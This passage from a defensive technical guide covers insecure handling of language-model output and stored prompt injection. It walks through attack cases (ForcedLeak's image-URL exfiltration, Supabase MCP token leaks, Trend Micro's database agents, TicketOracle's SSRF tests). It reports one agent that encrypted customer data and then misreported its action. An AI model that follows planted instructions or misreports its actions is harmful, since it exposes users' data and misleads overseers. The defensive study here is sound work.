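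Trend Micro advises owners of copies to use placeholders, restrict table names to a fixed list and reject commands that contain a semicolon, which usually separates one SQL statement from the next. Its sample patch is weaker than this advice suggests, because the patched server still accepts the command text from whoever calls it and only adds a way to send values separately. If the calling model writes a customer's words into the command instead of sending them separately, the semicolon check is the only new protection.

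### Browsers

A support agent's dashboard might show `customer_name` at the top of each ticket. Email programs often write a sender as `Anna Berg <anna@example.com>`, and the model may copy all of it into that field. If the dashboard inserts this text directly into a page, the browser treats the part in angle brackets as an unknown HTML tag and displays only "Anna Berg". An attacker could use the same flaw for cross-site scripting, by supplying a tag that runs a script with the support agent's access on that page.

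The remedy is output encoding, which replaces special characters with codes that the browser displays as text:

```html
Anna Berg &lt;anna@example.com&gt;
```

Many web frameworks encode values automatically, but developers sometimes turn this off so that a model's headings and bullet points appear as formatted text. They then need a sanitizer, a library that removes all HTML tags except those on a list of harmless ones.

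*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which DeepSeek's chat page rendered a model's reply as active HTML. A script in the reply could read the token that kept the user logged in. The attacker's text was encoded, and the model decoded it. A filter on the incoming message could therefore have missed the script, but HTML-encoding the reply would have stopped it from running.

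A page can also leak data without running a script. If the dashboard renders summaries as Markdown, a simple formatting language, the browser automatically requests any image that a summary links to, and the image's address can carry data to whoever runs the server. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP's latest list explicitly covers programs that fetch linked resources this way. In the ticket run, the leak would be small if the model saw only one email, though the sender could learn that somebody had opened the ticket. Showing summaries as plain text prevents the leak. The firm can also set a Content Security Policy, which limits where the browser may load images and scripts from.

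The database should hold the name's original characters, and each program that uses the name should encode it for its own purpose when displaying it. If the load step stored an encoded version, a printed letter would show the customer `&lt;` instead of `<`. Even within one web page, text inside a script needs different encoding from text in a paragraph.

### Spreadsheets

If a manager exports the week's tickets to a comma-separated (CSV) file and opens it in a spreadsheet program, the program treats any cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. Many programs do the same with a leading plus, minus or at sign, so a summary that reads "-refund" may appear as an error. A malicious formula could send the contents of other cells to an outside address or, in some configurations, start another program. Spreadsheet programs usually display a warning first, but the manager may click through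 it because the file came from the firm's own system.

Quotation marks around each CSV field don't stop a spreadsheet from treating the field as a formula. They show where a field begins and ends, and the spreadsheet removes them before it looks for formulas, just as a JSON parser removes backslashes. A better method is to write a real spreadsheet file and set the type of each free-text cell to text. If the firm must use CSV, the export code can put an apostrophe before a risky first character in free-text fields, but other software that imports the file will treat the apostrophe as part of the data.

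### Template engines and shells

A template engine fills gaps in a standard text, such as the greeting in a letter. These two lines, for the Python template engine Jinja2, look similar:

```python
env.from_string("Dear {{ name }}").render(name=record["customer_name"])
env.from_string("Dear " + record["customer_name"]).render()
```

In the first line, the template is fixed and the name is a value. In the second, the name becomes part of the template, so the engine evaluates any expression in the name. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an agent application that passed the model's entire reply to Jinja2 as a template. Jinja2 expressions can reach Python's own functions, so an attacker who influenced the reply could run commands on the server. The remedy is to keep the template fixed, as in the first line. If the letter is sent as an HTML email, the name also needs HTML encoding.

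A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and it treats semicolons, among other characters, as instructions. Suppose the firm prints an address label for each customer with a command-line program. It should start that program directly and pass the name as a separate argument:

```python
subprocess.run(["print-label", "--", record["customer_name"]])
```

No shell is involved, so a semicolon in the name has no special effect. In many programs, the two dashes mark the end of the options, so a name that begins with a dash is not read as an option. The label program must still handle the name safely, so a library function that does the same job is often simpler.

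Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also describe a flaw that Snyk Labs reported in `aws-mcp-server`, a tool that lets models run command-line programs for Amazon's cloud. The server built its commands unsafely, so text in a model's tool call could add another command. Developers often run such a server on their own computers, where an outsider can't connect to it, but an attacker could still exploit the flaw by planting text in a code repository. If a developer's coding assistant read that text, the text could influence the assistant's next tool call. The extra command would then run with the server's permissions, which might include access to the developer's cloud account.

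### Object deserializers

Programs often save an object as text (serialization) and rebuild it later (deserialization). The saved text must record what kind of object it describes. LangChain, the framework behind the text-to-SQL chatbots that Pedro and colleagues attacked, uses a reserved key for this. GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) explains that LangChain's saving functions didn't escape ordinary data that contained the same key. LangChain therefore loaded such data as one of its own objects, much as the SQL engine treated O'Brien's apostrophe as the end of a string.

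An attacker could use the flaw to extract secrets, such as API keys, from the server's environment variables. The attacker could also make the program create certain LangChain objects, some of which contact the network or handle files as soon as they are created. The most common route was extra fields attached to a model's response, which prompt injection can influence. Programs that loaded only data they had saved themselves were vulnerable too, because the planted key was already in the data when they saved it.

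Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of LangChain's core package escape the key. By default, their loading functions also now accept only a fixed list of classes, don't read secrets from the environment and block Jinja2 templates. These restrictions should limit the damage from any further escaping mistake.

The ticket firm avoids this kind of flaw if it parses replies with an ordinary JSON parser, which by default produces only simple values, lists and dictionaries. Formats that can rebuild arbitrary objects, such as Python's pickle, are unsafe for any data an outsider could have written.

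### Other destinations

The same reasoning applies wherever a program acts on a value. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also discuss XML parsers, web requests and record lookups, and OWASP adds file paths. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 edition includes terminals, the text windows where programmers run commands. MITRE notes that control codes can clear a terminal's screen, create a fake prompt and, in some terminals, run code.

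| Destination | What a value could do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| XML parser | make the parser read a local file or internal address | turn off document type definitions and external entities |
| Web request from the server | point to an internal service | build the address from a checked ID and a list of permitted hosts |
| Record lookup | identify another customer's order | check that the current user may see the record |
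| File path | lead outside the intended folder | let the program choose the file name |
| Terminal | hide text or imitate a prompt | remove control characters |

Encoding does not prevent the record lookup, because another customer's order number contains no special characters. In one case that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite, a shop's chatbot gave out other people's email addresses and shipping details after the model passed a valid order number to a lookup function that never checked who was asking.

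### How OWASP and MITRE classify these flaws

OWASP groups all of these mistakes under improper output handling, which it defines as insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of model output before it passes to other components. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so a program that passes the output on unchecked gives that person indirect access to whatever receives it. OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user, which means trusting its output no more than text typed into a public web form.

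Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in OWASP's 2026 list, the largest drop of any entry, even though its scope grew. Invicti, which sells security testing software, attributes the drop to the other risks becoming more urgent. That may be right, but a ranking only compares risks with one another, so it can't show whether output flaws became more or less common. According to Respan, the label LLM05 changed from improper output handling in 2025 to data and model poisoning in 2026, so a security report should give the year with the number.

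MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses covers the same problem in *CWE-1426*, an entry for products that use a generative AI component without adequately checking that its output follows their security, content or privacy policy. A working group wrote the entry in mid-2024 and published it quickly, intending to improve it later.

MITRE discourages analysts from using this entry to label real vulnerabilities. It asks them to look for the root cause, which may be an older weakness such as command injection, code injection or improper escaping. According to the entry, many vulnerabilities attributed to prompt injection appear to be ordinary injection flaws whose input comes from a model instead of directly from an attacker. MITRE compares them to second-order SQL injection.

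In line with this advice, the AnythingLLM case is labeled as SQL injection and the LangChain case as deserialization of untrusted data. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists only three vulnerabilities under the newer entry, one of them in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. That count is a poor measure of how common such flaws are, because MITRE tells analysts to choose another label.

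The older labels are also more useful to developers. The remedies in CWE-1426 include running the model without special privileges and monitoring its output, which are sensible but general. A developer who learns that a program has a SQL injection flaw knows to look for a query built by joining strings and replace it with a parameterized one.

### Whether the model creates the flaw

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian make a similar argument about web applications. They write that a model usually doesn't create the vulnerability, but carries an attacker's influence to a component that is already vulnerable. They give eight examples, each named after a familiar web vulnerability. They took five from earlier research or public reports and constructed the other three by analogy.

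The cases above mostly support this claim. The joined query in AnythingLLM would be a flaw even if a person typed the table name. But a model can make an old flaw easier for outsiders to reach, as with `aws-mcp-server`, which they couldn't contact directly. Sloppy code in an internal tool may cause little trouble while only staff can type into it, but become dangerous once a model passes it text from customers' emails. The claim fits text-to-SQL less well, because there the model writes the command itself.

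The researchers built TicketOracle, a concert information site with a chatbot, to find out how much the choice of model matters. The chatbot had one tool, which fetched any web address the model supplied. An administrative service on the same machine accepted requests only from local programs, so an outsider could not contact it directly but could try to get the model to fetch one of its addresses. This attack, server-side request forgery, is another example of a confused deputy.

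The researchers tested five scenarios on seven models in April 2026, running each combination ten times. In four scenarios, the attacker typed requests into the chat to find out which network ports were in use, read users' records, delete data, or delete data through an address that returned an empty reply. In the fifth, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review, which the chatbot read when another visitor asked about the concert. The table shows how many of the ten attacks succeeded. The chatbot had no written restrictions in the first four scenarios, but in the last column its prompt listed the permitted addresses and told it to refuse all others.

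| Model | Find ports | Read records | Delete data | Delete, empty reply | Planted review, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

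With the written rules in place, all seven models refused the direct requests. For the planted review, successful attacks fell from five to none on GPT-oss but rose from six to ten on Llama. For this test, the researchers had also added to the review a false claim that the list of permitted addresses had grown. The more persuasive text could explain the increase for Llama, so the result doesn't show that the rules made the model less safe.

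The ten trials for each combination took place in a single conversation, so a model's earlier answers could influence its later ones. Claude's refusals, for example, became shorter as the request was repeated. A score of ten out of ten is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from ten separate conversations. A score of zero doesn't show that a model is immune, because the researchers did not refine their attacks against the models that resisted. GPT-5.2 scored zero here, but planted SQL often succeeded against it in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

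TicketOracle's fetching tool had the same flaw in every test, and the choice of model only affected how often an attacker could exploit it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply an event ID, which ordinary code checks and turns into an address. They did not test that design, but its protection would not depend on which of the seven models the site used, because none of them could supply an internal address.

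## Stored text that a later model reads

The concert review planted on TicketOracle and the job postings planted in the tests by Pedro and colleagues were both stored prompt injections. The harm such text can cause depends on what the later model can read and do.

### How a summary carries an instruction

An innocent email can show the mechanism, such as a complaint about a late parcel that ends with "Please forward this to your manager."

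1. The first model reads the email and returns a row. Its summary mentions the late parcel and the customer's wish that a manager see the message.
2. The load step writes the row to `tickets` with a parameterized insert.
3. At the end of the month, an assistant that can send email fetches all the summaries to draft a report.
4. The program joins the summaries to the assistant's instructions in a single prompt.
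5. The assistant may mention the request in its report, or it may carry it out and forward the ticket.

The first model worked correctly, because a good summary includes what the customer wants. The insert also worked correctly, storing the string exactly as it was, so the string reaches step 4 unchanged. A parameterized query at step 3 would return the same words. Escaping would not change the request either, because it contains no special characters.

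An attacker would ask for something worse and word the request so that the first model kept it in the summary. Summarizing offers some protection, since a short paraphrase may lose the wording that an attack depends on. But an attacker whose email takes control of the first model can determine the whole summary. The firm might not notice this in testing, because the first model has no tools and its output would be a valid row.

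### Comparison with second-order SQL injection

The monthly archiving job that was open to second-order SQL injection had a similar flaw, because its developer also trusted text from the firm's own database.

Using a placeholder for each value fixes the archiving job permanently, but the report assistant's prompt has no equivalent, so the developer has to limit what the assistant can reach. Testing is also less informative for prompt injection. The apostrophe in O'Brien breaks a badly built query every time, so a test will expose the fault, but a model may ignore a planted request in one run and follow it in the next.

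### Trend Micro's tests of database agents

Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes Pandora, an experimental agent that Trend Micro built to study these attacks. Pandora was a text-to-SQL system that answered questions using data in Chinook, a sample database that contained both users' own records and restricted data. It classified each question before generating a query, then summarized the query's result.

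The stored injection attacked the summarizing step. In Park's scenario, a customer plants text in a field such as feedback or delivery instructions. When a customer service representative later asks for that customer's purchase record, the planted text enters the prompt with the rest of the row. Instead of summarizing the purchases, the model writes a phishing email that looks like a notice from the company's IT department and sends it to colleagues. This works only if the service can send email after retrieving data. Otherwise, the representative would at worst receive a misleading summary.

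Park also describes an attack that can reach many users. Some systems search by meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. If such a system stores an embedding of each entry's title along with the entry's content, an attacker can submit an entry whose title resembles a common question. The system will then retrieve the attacker's content for anyone who asks a similar question, so the attacker doesn't have to guess which record an employee will open.

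Park recommended input sanitization, better detection of a user's intent and strict access controls. Trend Micro has since become more skeptical of input sanitization. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III*, from the company's 2026 series on the subject, lists it among the defenses that don't stop these attacks, because the text is ordinary language that arrives through normal forms. The later view is more convincing. A filter wouldn't flag "Please forward this to your manager", and removing every request from customers' emails would remove most of what a firm needs to summarize.

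The 2026 series demonstrates attacks with more serious consequences. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park describes a support ticket that causes an agent to post authentication tokens in a public comment thread. The agent reached its PostgreSQL database through a server advertised as read-only, but a known flaw let queries bypass that restriction. Users had downloaded the server more than 100,000 times. Docker Hub, which distributed it, removed it after Trend Micro reported the problem in January 2026.

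In another demonstration, a ticket caused an agent to encrypt every customer's email address with the database's own encryption functions. The agent then reported only that it had updated the ticket's priority. TrendAI reproduced this on six models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1. The main defenses it recommends don't depend on the model:

- Row-level security limits the agent to the rows its current task needs.
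- A proxy between the agent and the database permits only listed operations on listed tables and columns.
- A person approves bulk changes after seeing the actual SQL, because the agent's own description may be false.
- Fake records, which no legitimate task uses, trigger an alert when an agent reads them.

TrendAI also recommends separating the model that reads from the model that acts. It explains where each control would interrupt the encryption attack, but it doesn't measure how well the controls work together or how often they would block legitimate requests.

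### ForcedLeak: a sales lead read by an agent

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores a company's contacts and sales records. Its Web-to-Lead feature adds website visitors who fill in a form to that database as sales leads. Employees can then ask Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, about a lead. Noma Security, an AI security company, found that a visitor could use the form to extract other people's data, and reported the flaw to Salesforce on July 28, 2025.

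*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a security forum repost of Noma's report. The vulnerable field was the form's Description, which accepted 42,000 characters, while the name, company and email fields accepted 40 to 80. In the test, an employee asked the agent to check a lead, answer the lead's questions and draft an email with the results. The agent, which could also query the company's other leads, collected their email addresses and put them in an image URL. The request for that image sent them to Noma's server.

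Salesforce's Content Security Policy should have blocked the image, but its list of permitted domains included one whose registration had expired. Noma bought that domain for $5, so the policy no longer prevented data from being sent to a domain outside Salesforce's control.

The employee had told the agent to answer the lead's questions, so the agent had to take requests from the Description. Even a model that could perfectly distinguish an employee's instructions from a visitor's text would have had to answer some of those requests. The more basic fault was that the agent could access other people's records when answering a visitor's question.

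Salesforce regained the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output, according to The Hacker News (2025). The company described this as a control against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". The list blocks one way for data to leave, but planted text could still put a false statement into the employee's draft email.

In August 2025, Salesforce also began making Agentforce get human confirmation before actions such as updating a contact, canceling an order or resetting a password, according to its *Security Advisories*. Salesforce did not link this change to ForcedLeak, and the change wouldn't have stopped the leak, because loading an image is not one of those actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* calls approval of every step impractical for a database agent, since the number of approval requests grows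 with the user's questions and the agent's steps.

### Supabase: a support ticket read by a coding assistant

Supabase provides PostgreSQL databases and publishes an MCP server that lets coding assistants, such as the one in the code editor Cursor, query those databases. In 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how a customer could exploit this connection by filing a support ticket. Willison (2025) quotes their account in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

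The planted text was in the ticket's message, and the assistant read it when a developer asked for the latest tickets. The assistant connected to the database through `service_role`, an account exempt from row-level security, so it could read a private table of integration tokens (credentials for other services) and copy them into a new message on the attacker's ticket. The attacker only had to open the ticket to see them.

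Willison calls it the "lethal trifecta" when a model has access to private data, reads text that may be malicious and can send data to the attacker. ForcedLeak met the same three conditions, with the image as the means of sending data out. In the Supabase case, a single server provided all three.

Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode. According to the project's instructions on GitHub, this mode runs queries as a read-only database user and turns off the tools that make changes. With it on, the assistant could not write to the ticket, but it could still read the tokens and might reveal them through another connected tool.

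Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) states that no customer had reported a data leak through the server. Supabase had added warnings around query results telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had tested the warnings on weaker models that were easier to mislead. It had also experimented with models that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, so the company now advises developers never to connect an agent directly to live production data, and to use a development database or anonymized data instead.

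That is sound advice for software developers, who can usually work with invented tickets, but it doesn't help the ticket firm, because its monthly report has to describe what real customers wrote.

### Dropping the model's privileges

David C quotes a rule under which a model has no more privileges than the party whose text it is reading. The rule would have prevented both leaks, but only if the party for stored text is whoever wrote it. If the program instead applies the privileges of the employee who asked the question or the account that runs the query, the leaks would still have happened.

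Under this rule, an agent that had read a website visitor's Description field couldn't query the company's sales leads, because the visitor can't read them. A Supabase developer's assistant would lose access to the token table as soon as it read a customer's ticket.

However, if the assistant had read the tokens earlier in the same conversation, they would still be in its prompt after its database access ended. Customers may add messages to their own tickets, so the assistant would keep that privilege and could use it to post the tokens. A program that applies the rule should therefore process each stranger's text in a new request that contains no private data.

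The rule is also hard to apply when a model reads many people's text at once. If the monthly report draws on 2,000 tickets, the assistant should have only the privileges that all 2,000 customers share. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent it from reading the tickets together, because no customer may see another's. In a looser, more practical version, ordinary code fetches the summaries, the model gets no tools, and the program shows the report to the manager as plain text. A planted instruction could still distort the report, but it couldn't make the model send an email or look up a record.

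The rule makes the assistant less convenient, because it can't forward an urgent complaint or check an order halfway through the report, and somebody has to do these tasks separately. David C reports no test of the rule. Its basic protection hardly needs one, because a model without an email tool can't send email. A test would be more useful for measuring how much of its work an assistant can still do under the rule.

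Row-level security can limit which records an injected instruction exposes. TrendAI describes an agent that extracted details from customers' passport images and, after reading hidden text in one image, leaked other customers' records. If the database had limited the agent's session to the current customer, the same query would have returned only that customer's row.

### Tracking where data came from

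To apply the privilege rule, a program needs a record of who wrote each piece of text, and most tables don't have one. If an employee corrects a summary by hand, nothing in the `tickets` table distinguishes it from a summary that came from a customer's email.

Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, propose data flow control, in which the database checks which stored rows contributed to each row of a query's result. For prompt injection, they suggest adding a `sanitized` column to every table. Anything a user or an agent writes starts as false, and it becomes true after some check, such as a person's review. Their policy, applied to the ticket table, would be:

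```
POLICY OVER tickets
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

`bool_and` is true only if every contributing row is marked true. If any is not, the database leaves that row out of the result, so its text never reaches the model's prompt. Suppose the table contains three tickets:

| `ticket_id` | `category` | `sanitized` |
|---|---|---|
| 4471 | delivery | true |
| 4472 | delivery | false |
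| 4473 | billing | true |

A query for all summaries returns tickets 4471 and 4473. After the system rewrites it, a count of tickets by category would in effect become:

```sql
SELECT category, count(*)
FROM tickets
GROUP BY category
HAVING bool_and(sanitized);
```

This returns a count of one for billing and no count for delivery, because the delivery count depends partly on ticket 4472. The missing number could not have carried an instruction, so the policy removes useful information without improving safety. Separate marks for closed and free-text fields would avoid this but require more bookkeeping. The firm could also have the policy stop the whole query with an error, so that the manager at least knows something is missing.

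The larger difficulty is deciding when to mark text as sanitized. The database tracks the mark reliably, but the mark is only as reliable as the check behind it. One check that Summers and colleagues mention is a regular expression (a pattern that software searches for in text), which is as easy to evade as any other filter for known phrases. Human review is better but defeats much of the purpose of processing 10,000 emails automatically. If the firm reviews nothing, the report assistant gets no summaries.

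The 2025 paper's policies added almost no time to most of the queries, but the paper didn't test whether they resist prompt injection. The fuller system in *Data Flow Control* also had close to zero average overhead on five database engines, but that paper too presents defense against prompt injection as a possible use and doesn't test it. Both systems check one query at a time, so if an agent copies unsanitized text into a new table without its mark, a later query may let the text through.

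Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) did test a version of the idea against attacks in *Environment Steering*. Their system records the inputs and outputs of an agent's tools as database tables. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks whether the call's values came from permitted records. In one example, a user asks a shopping agent to buy a shirt again, and an advertisement in the user's email contains an instruction to buy diet pills as well. Both purchases look normal, but only the shirt's product number comes from the user's order history. The system blocks the other purchase and shows the agent which records it may use, so the agent can finish the original task.

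Across four benchmarks, this reduced attack success rates from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. The agents also completed up to 12.7% more of their legitimate tasks. Many other defenses make agents safer but less useful, whereas here the feedback helped agents recover from a blocked action.

These results depend on having a suitable policy for each task. Summers and colleagues used a model to draft the policies, based them on the benchmarks' own safety requirements and checked them by hand. A firm would have to work out its own requirements. Some policies also rely on a model to judge meaning, for example whether a file contains a secret key, and that judgment can be wrong.

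The ticket firm might need only a few policies, because its report assistant does the same job every month. One policy could allow emails only to addresses on the firm's staff list. The assistant could then forward a complaint to a manager but couldn't send it to an outside address that appeared in a customer's summary. The policy wouldn't stop the phishing email in Park's scenario, which went to staff, so the firm would also need to restrict what the assistant can write.

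## What a JSON schema enforces and what it leaves open

The ticket firm can also restrict what its first model writes when it reads the emails, because each reply has to follow a JSON schema. The schema for one ticket looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "category": {"type": "string",
      "enum": ["delivery", "billing", "returns", "damage",
               "account", "product", "complaint", "other"]},
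    "urgency": {"type": "integer", "enum": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]},
    "refund_requested": {"type": "boolean"},
    "customer_name": {"type": "string"},
    "summary": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["category", "urgency", "refund_requested",
               "customer_name", "summary"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `enum` keyword gives a fixed list of choices, and the last rule forbids any field that the schema doesn't name. The ticket ID is absent because the load step supplies it.

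The same schema can give strong or weak protection depending on how the firm uses it. The firm can paste it into the prompt, check finished replies against it, or use it to restrict which tokens the model can produce.

### Asking, checking and constraining

If the firm only asks for JSON in the prompt, nothing enforces the request. The model may write a sentence before the JSON, leave out a field or invent one. If the model follows instructions injected through an email, they can change the output's format as easily as its content.

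After the model has finished, ordinary code parses the reply, compares it with the schema, and rejects it or asks the model to try again if it doesn't match. Python developers often use the Pydantic library for this. This keeps malformed replies out of the database, though each retry takes time and costs money. Code can also enforce rules that JSON Schema can't express, such as requiring a stated total to match the number of items in a list.

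Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break the format while the model is writing. This requires access to the model's probabilities for every possible next token. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that hosted services such as OpenAI's did not provide that access, so their customers could not use the method. The providers have since built it into their services.

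OpenAI's JSON mode, introduced in 2023, makes a model produce valid JSON but doesn't require any particular fields, so `{"note": "hello"}` would be an acceptable reply to a customer's email. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a version that follows the developer's schema. Anthropic and Google now offer similar features. Developers still need to check whether they have turned on schema enforcement or only JSON output. On Google's cloud platform, a request for JSON without a schema is only a "strong hint", according to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, and the model may occasionally return malformed JSON.

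### How constrained decoding works

The software goes through these steps:

1. Before the model starts, it compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every acceptable reply.
2. While the model writes, a parser keeps track of the current position in the grammar. After `"urgency":`, for example, the grammar expects a whole number from 1 to 5.
3. From that position, the software works out which tokens could come next in an acceptable reply. This set is called the mask.
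4. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. In practice, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, it sets the token's score to minus infinity before the scores become probabilities.
5. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, selects a token and returns to step 2.

Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, gives a formula for steps 4 and 5. Let p(v) be the model's own probability for token v, and let Z be the total probability of all the tokens in the mask. The new probability q(v) is:

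```text
q(v) = p(v) / Z    if v is in the mask
q(v) = 0           otherwise
```

Suppose the model has written `{"category": "delivery", "urgency": ` and assigns these invented probabilities to the next token:

| Next token | Model's probability | In the mask? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"`, to begin a word such as "high" | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| `4` | 0.20 | yes | 0.50 |
| `5` | 0.12 | yes | 0.30 |
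| `3` | 0.06 | yes | 0.15 |
| `1` or `2` | 0.02 | yes | 0.05 |
| anything else | 0.10 | no | 0 |

The tokens in the mask have a total probability of 0.40, so the software divides each of their probabilities by 0.40. The model would most likely have written a word, but now it has to write a number. If it writes `4`, the grammar allows only a comma next, because 42 is not on the list and more fields must follow. The name `refund_requested` must follow the comma, so the model has no choice to make until that field's value, which can be true or false.

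The software checks one token at a time, which can distort the result. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. Its example grammar accepts only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. A model that gives every string the same probability should therefore produce 00000 one time in 17. With masking, it produces 00000 half the time, because it picks 0 as the first digit half the time and the grammar then allows only zeros.

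Something similar could happen to a ticket about a defective kettle. The model might start to write "defect", which is not on the firm's list. If its first token is `de`, the mask permits it because "delivery" starts with the same letters, and the model then has to complete "delivery" even though "damage" was available. This is less likely if the model is given the choices in advance, and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that the company's service automatically adds a description of the expected format to the prompt.

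Field names also influence the values a model writes, because the model writes each name first and then reads it as part of the text so far. Le tested seven open models on math problems and changed only the wording of one field name, from `steps` to a sentence that asked the model to solve the problem step by step. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 89.1% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 60.5% to 48.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. Developers should therefore treat field names and lists of choices as part of the prompt and never put untrusted text in them, such as product names that outside sellers typed.

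Field order can matter for the same reason. If `summary` comes first, the model generates the urgency with its own summary already in context, including anything copied from the email. OpenAI's service follows the order in the schema, while Anthropic's writes required fields before optional ones.

### What the guarantee covers

*Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that if the software applies the mask correctly, every reply the model completes will follow the grammar. Masking therefore rules out a bad format in completed replies, which prompt instructions and extra training can only make unlikely. It doesn't ensure that the model will finish its reply or that the content will be correct.

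Every completed reply the ticket firm gets therefore has the same five fields, each with a value of the right type. This holds even if an email completely controls the model, because the software derives the mask from the firm's schema, which the email can't change.

The schema also prevents undeclared actions, such as sending an email or paying a refund, because it has no field for them and the model can't add one. This holds only if the firm gives the model no tools in the same request. Anthropic explains that the grammar for a reply doesn't apply to tool calls, which have a separate setting, so a model with both a schema and an email tool might use the tool before it writes the JSON. The grammar also doesn't cover the model's reasoning before the reply, so a firm that stores that reasoning is storing free text.

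The schema does not restrict the text in the two free-text fields, so it accepts both the apostrophe in O'Brien and a summary that contains an instruction for a later model.

### Differences between providers

Each provider supports only part of JSON Schema. The table compares documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI (*Structured outputs*), and Google, which has one guide for the Gemini API (*Structured outputs*) and another for its cloud platform.

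| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini) | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of choices | yes, but capitalization may differ | yes | text and numbers | text only |
| Minimum and maximum number | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximum text length | no | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Pattern that text must match | simple patterns | yes | not listed | not listed |
| Fields outside the schema | always forbidden | always forbidden | developer can allow them | not listed |
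| Response to an unsupported rule | error | error | not stated | ignores the rule |

These differences affect even a simple field such as `urgency`, a whole number from 1 to 5. Anthropic's service doesn't support ranges, so the firm's schema lists all five values. If the schema declared only a whole number, the model could return 50 or -3. On Google's cloud platform, the firm would need to set a minimum and maximum instead, because lists of allowed values there can contain only text.

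A firm that moves to another provider should test its schema again, because the new service may ignore an unsupported rule instead of returning an error that would reveal the problem. The field would then be less restricted than the developer intended.

None of the four lists of supported features includes a maximum text length. OpenAI's documentation is ambiguous, because it also lists `maxLength` as unsupported for fine-tuned models, which suggests that other models may accept it. A pattern can limit length in some services, but Anthropic's service doesn't support patterns with large repetition ranges. The firm should therefore enforce any limit on `summary` in the load step or the database.

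#### How software kits handle unsupported rules

Anthropic also publishes software kits, libraries that help developers use its service. When a schema includes a range such as 1 to 5, most of the kits' helper functions remove the unsupported rule and add it to the field's description as text. The prompt then asks the model to follow the range, but constrained decoding does not enforce it. The functions may also check the reply against the original schema.

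Some helpers don't validate the reply. In TypeScript, the helper for schemas written with the Zod library does, but by default the helper for plain JSON schemas removes unsupported rules and doesn't validate the reply. A developer could therefore write `"maximum": 5`, see no error and receive a 9. The Java kit instead rejects schemas that contain unsupported rules.

#### Capitalization and missing information

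Anthropic warns that the model may return a choice with different capitalization, usually in the first letter of a word after a space. The service gives no error when this happens. If the firm had a category called "Late delivery", the model might return "Late Delivery", and the load step might reject the row or create a ninth category. Single lowercase words, as in the firm's schema, avoid the usual form of this problem. The load step should also ignore capitalization when it compares values.

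A required field can cause a less visible problem, because the model has to fill it even when the email contains no answer. OpenAI warns that the model may invent values if the input is unrelated to the schema. An empty email would still receive an urgency score from 1 to 5. The firm could allow `null`, meaning no value is available, and have an employee score the tickets marked that way.

### Refusals and unfinished replies

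A model may refuse to process an email for safety reasons, for example because a customer has included a threat. The refusal takes priority over the schema. Anthropic's service marks such a reply with the stop reason `refusal`, and OpenAI's puts the message in a separate `refusal` field. According to Anthropic, its service still returns the success code 200 and charges for the tokens. A program that checks only the status code might try to load the refusal as a ticket.

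A reply may also reach the maximum number of tokens before it is complete, which cuts off the JSON, possibly in the middle of the summary. Anthropic's service then reports the stop reason `max_tokens`, and the load step should check for this before it parses the reply. Retrying with a higher limit often helps, but not if the model is stuck repeating itself.

*Lot Machine Multimodal Lot Extraction from Auction Catalogs* (Zinnen, Mund and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with harmless documents. Old auction catalogs often use a row of dots to connect an item with its price. In early tests, these dots caused Gemini models to generate dots until the requests timed out. Telling the models to ignore dotted lines solved the problem. A grammar would not necessarily prevent such a loop, because a free-text field with no length limit can contain any number of dots.

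If one email in 1,000 produces a refusal or an unfinished reply, a run of 10,000 emails leaves about ten customers without a row. The firm needs to record these failures and pass the emails to an employee. Otherwise, the database will look complete but lack some of the most unusual messages.

### How much information one email can place in a row

The schema's three closed fields allow only 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 combinations of values, no matter how someone words an email.

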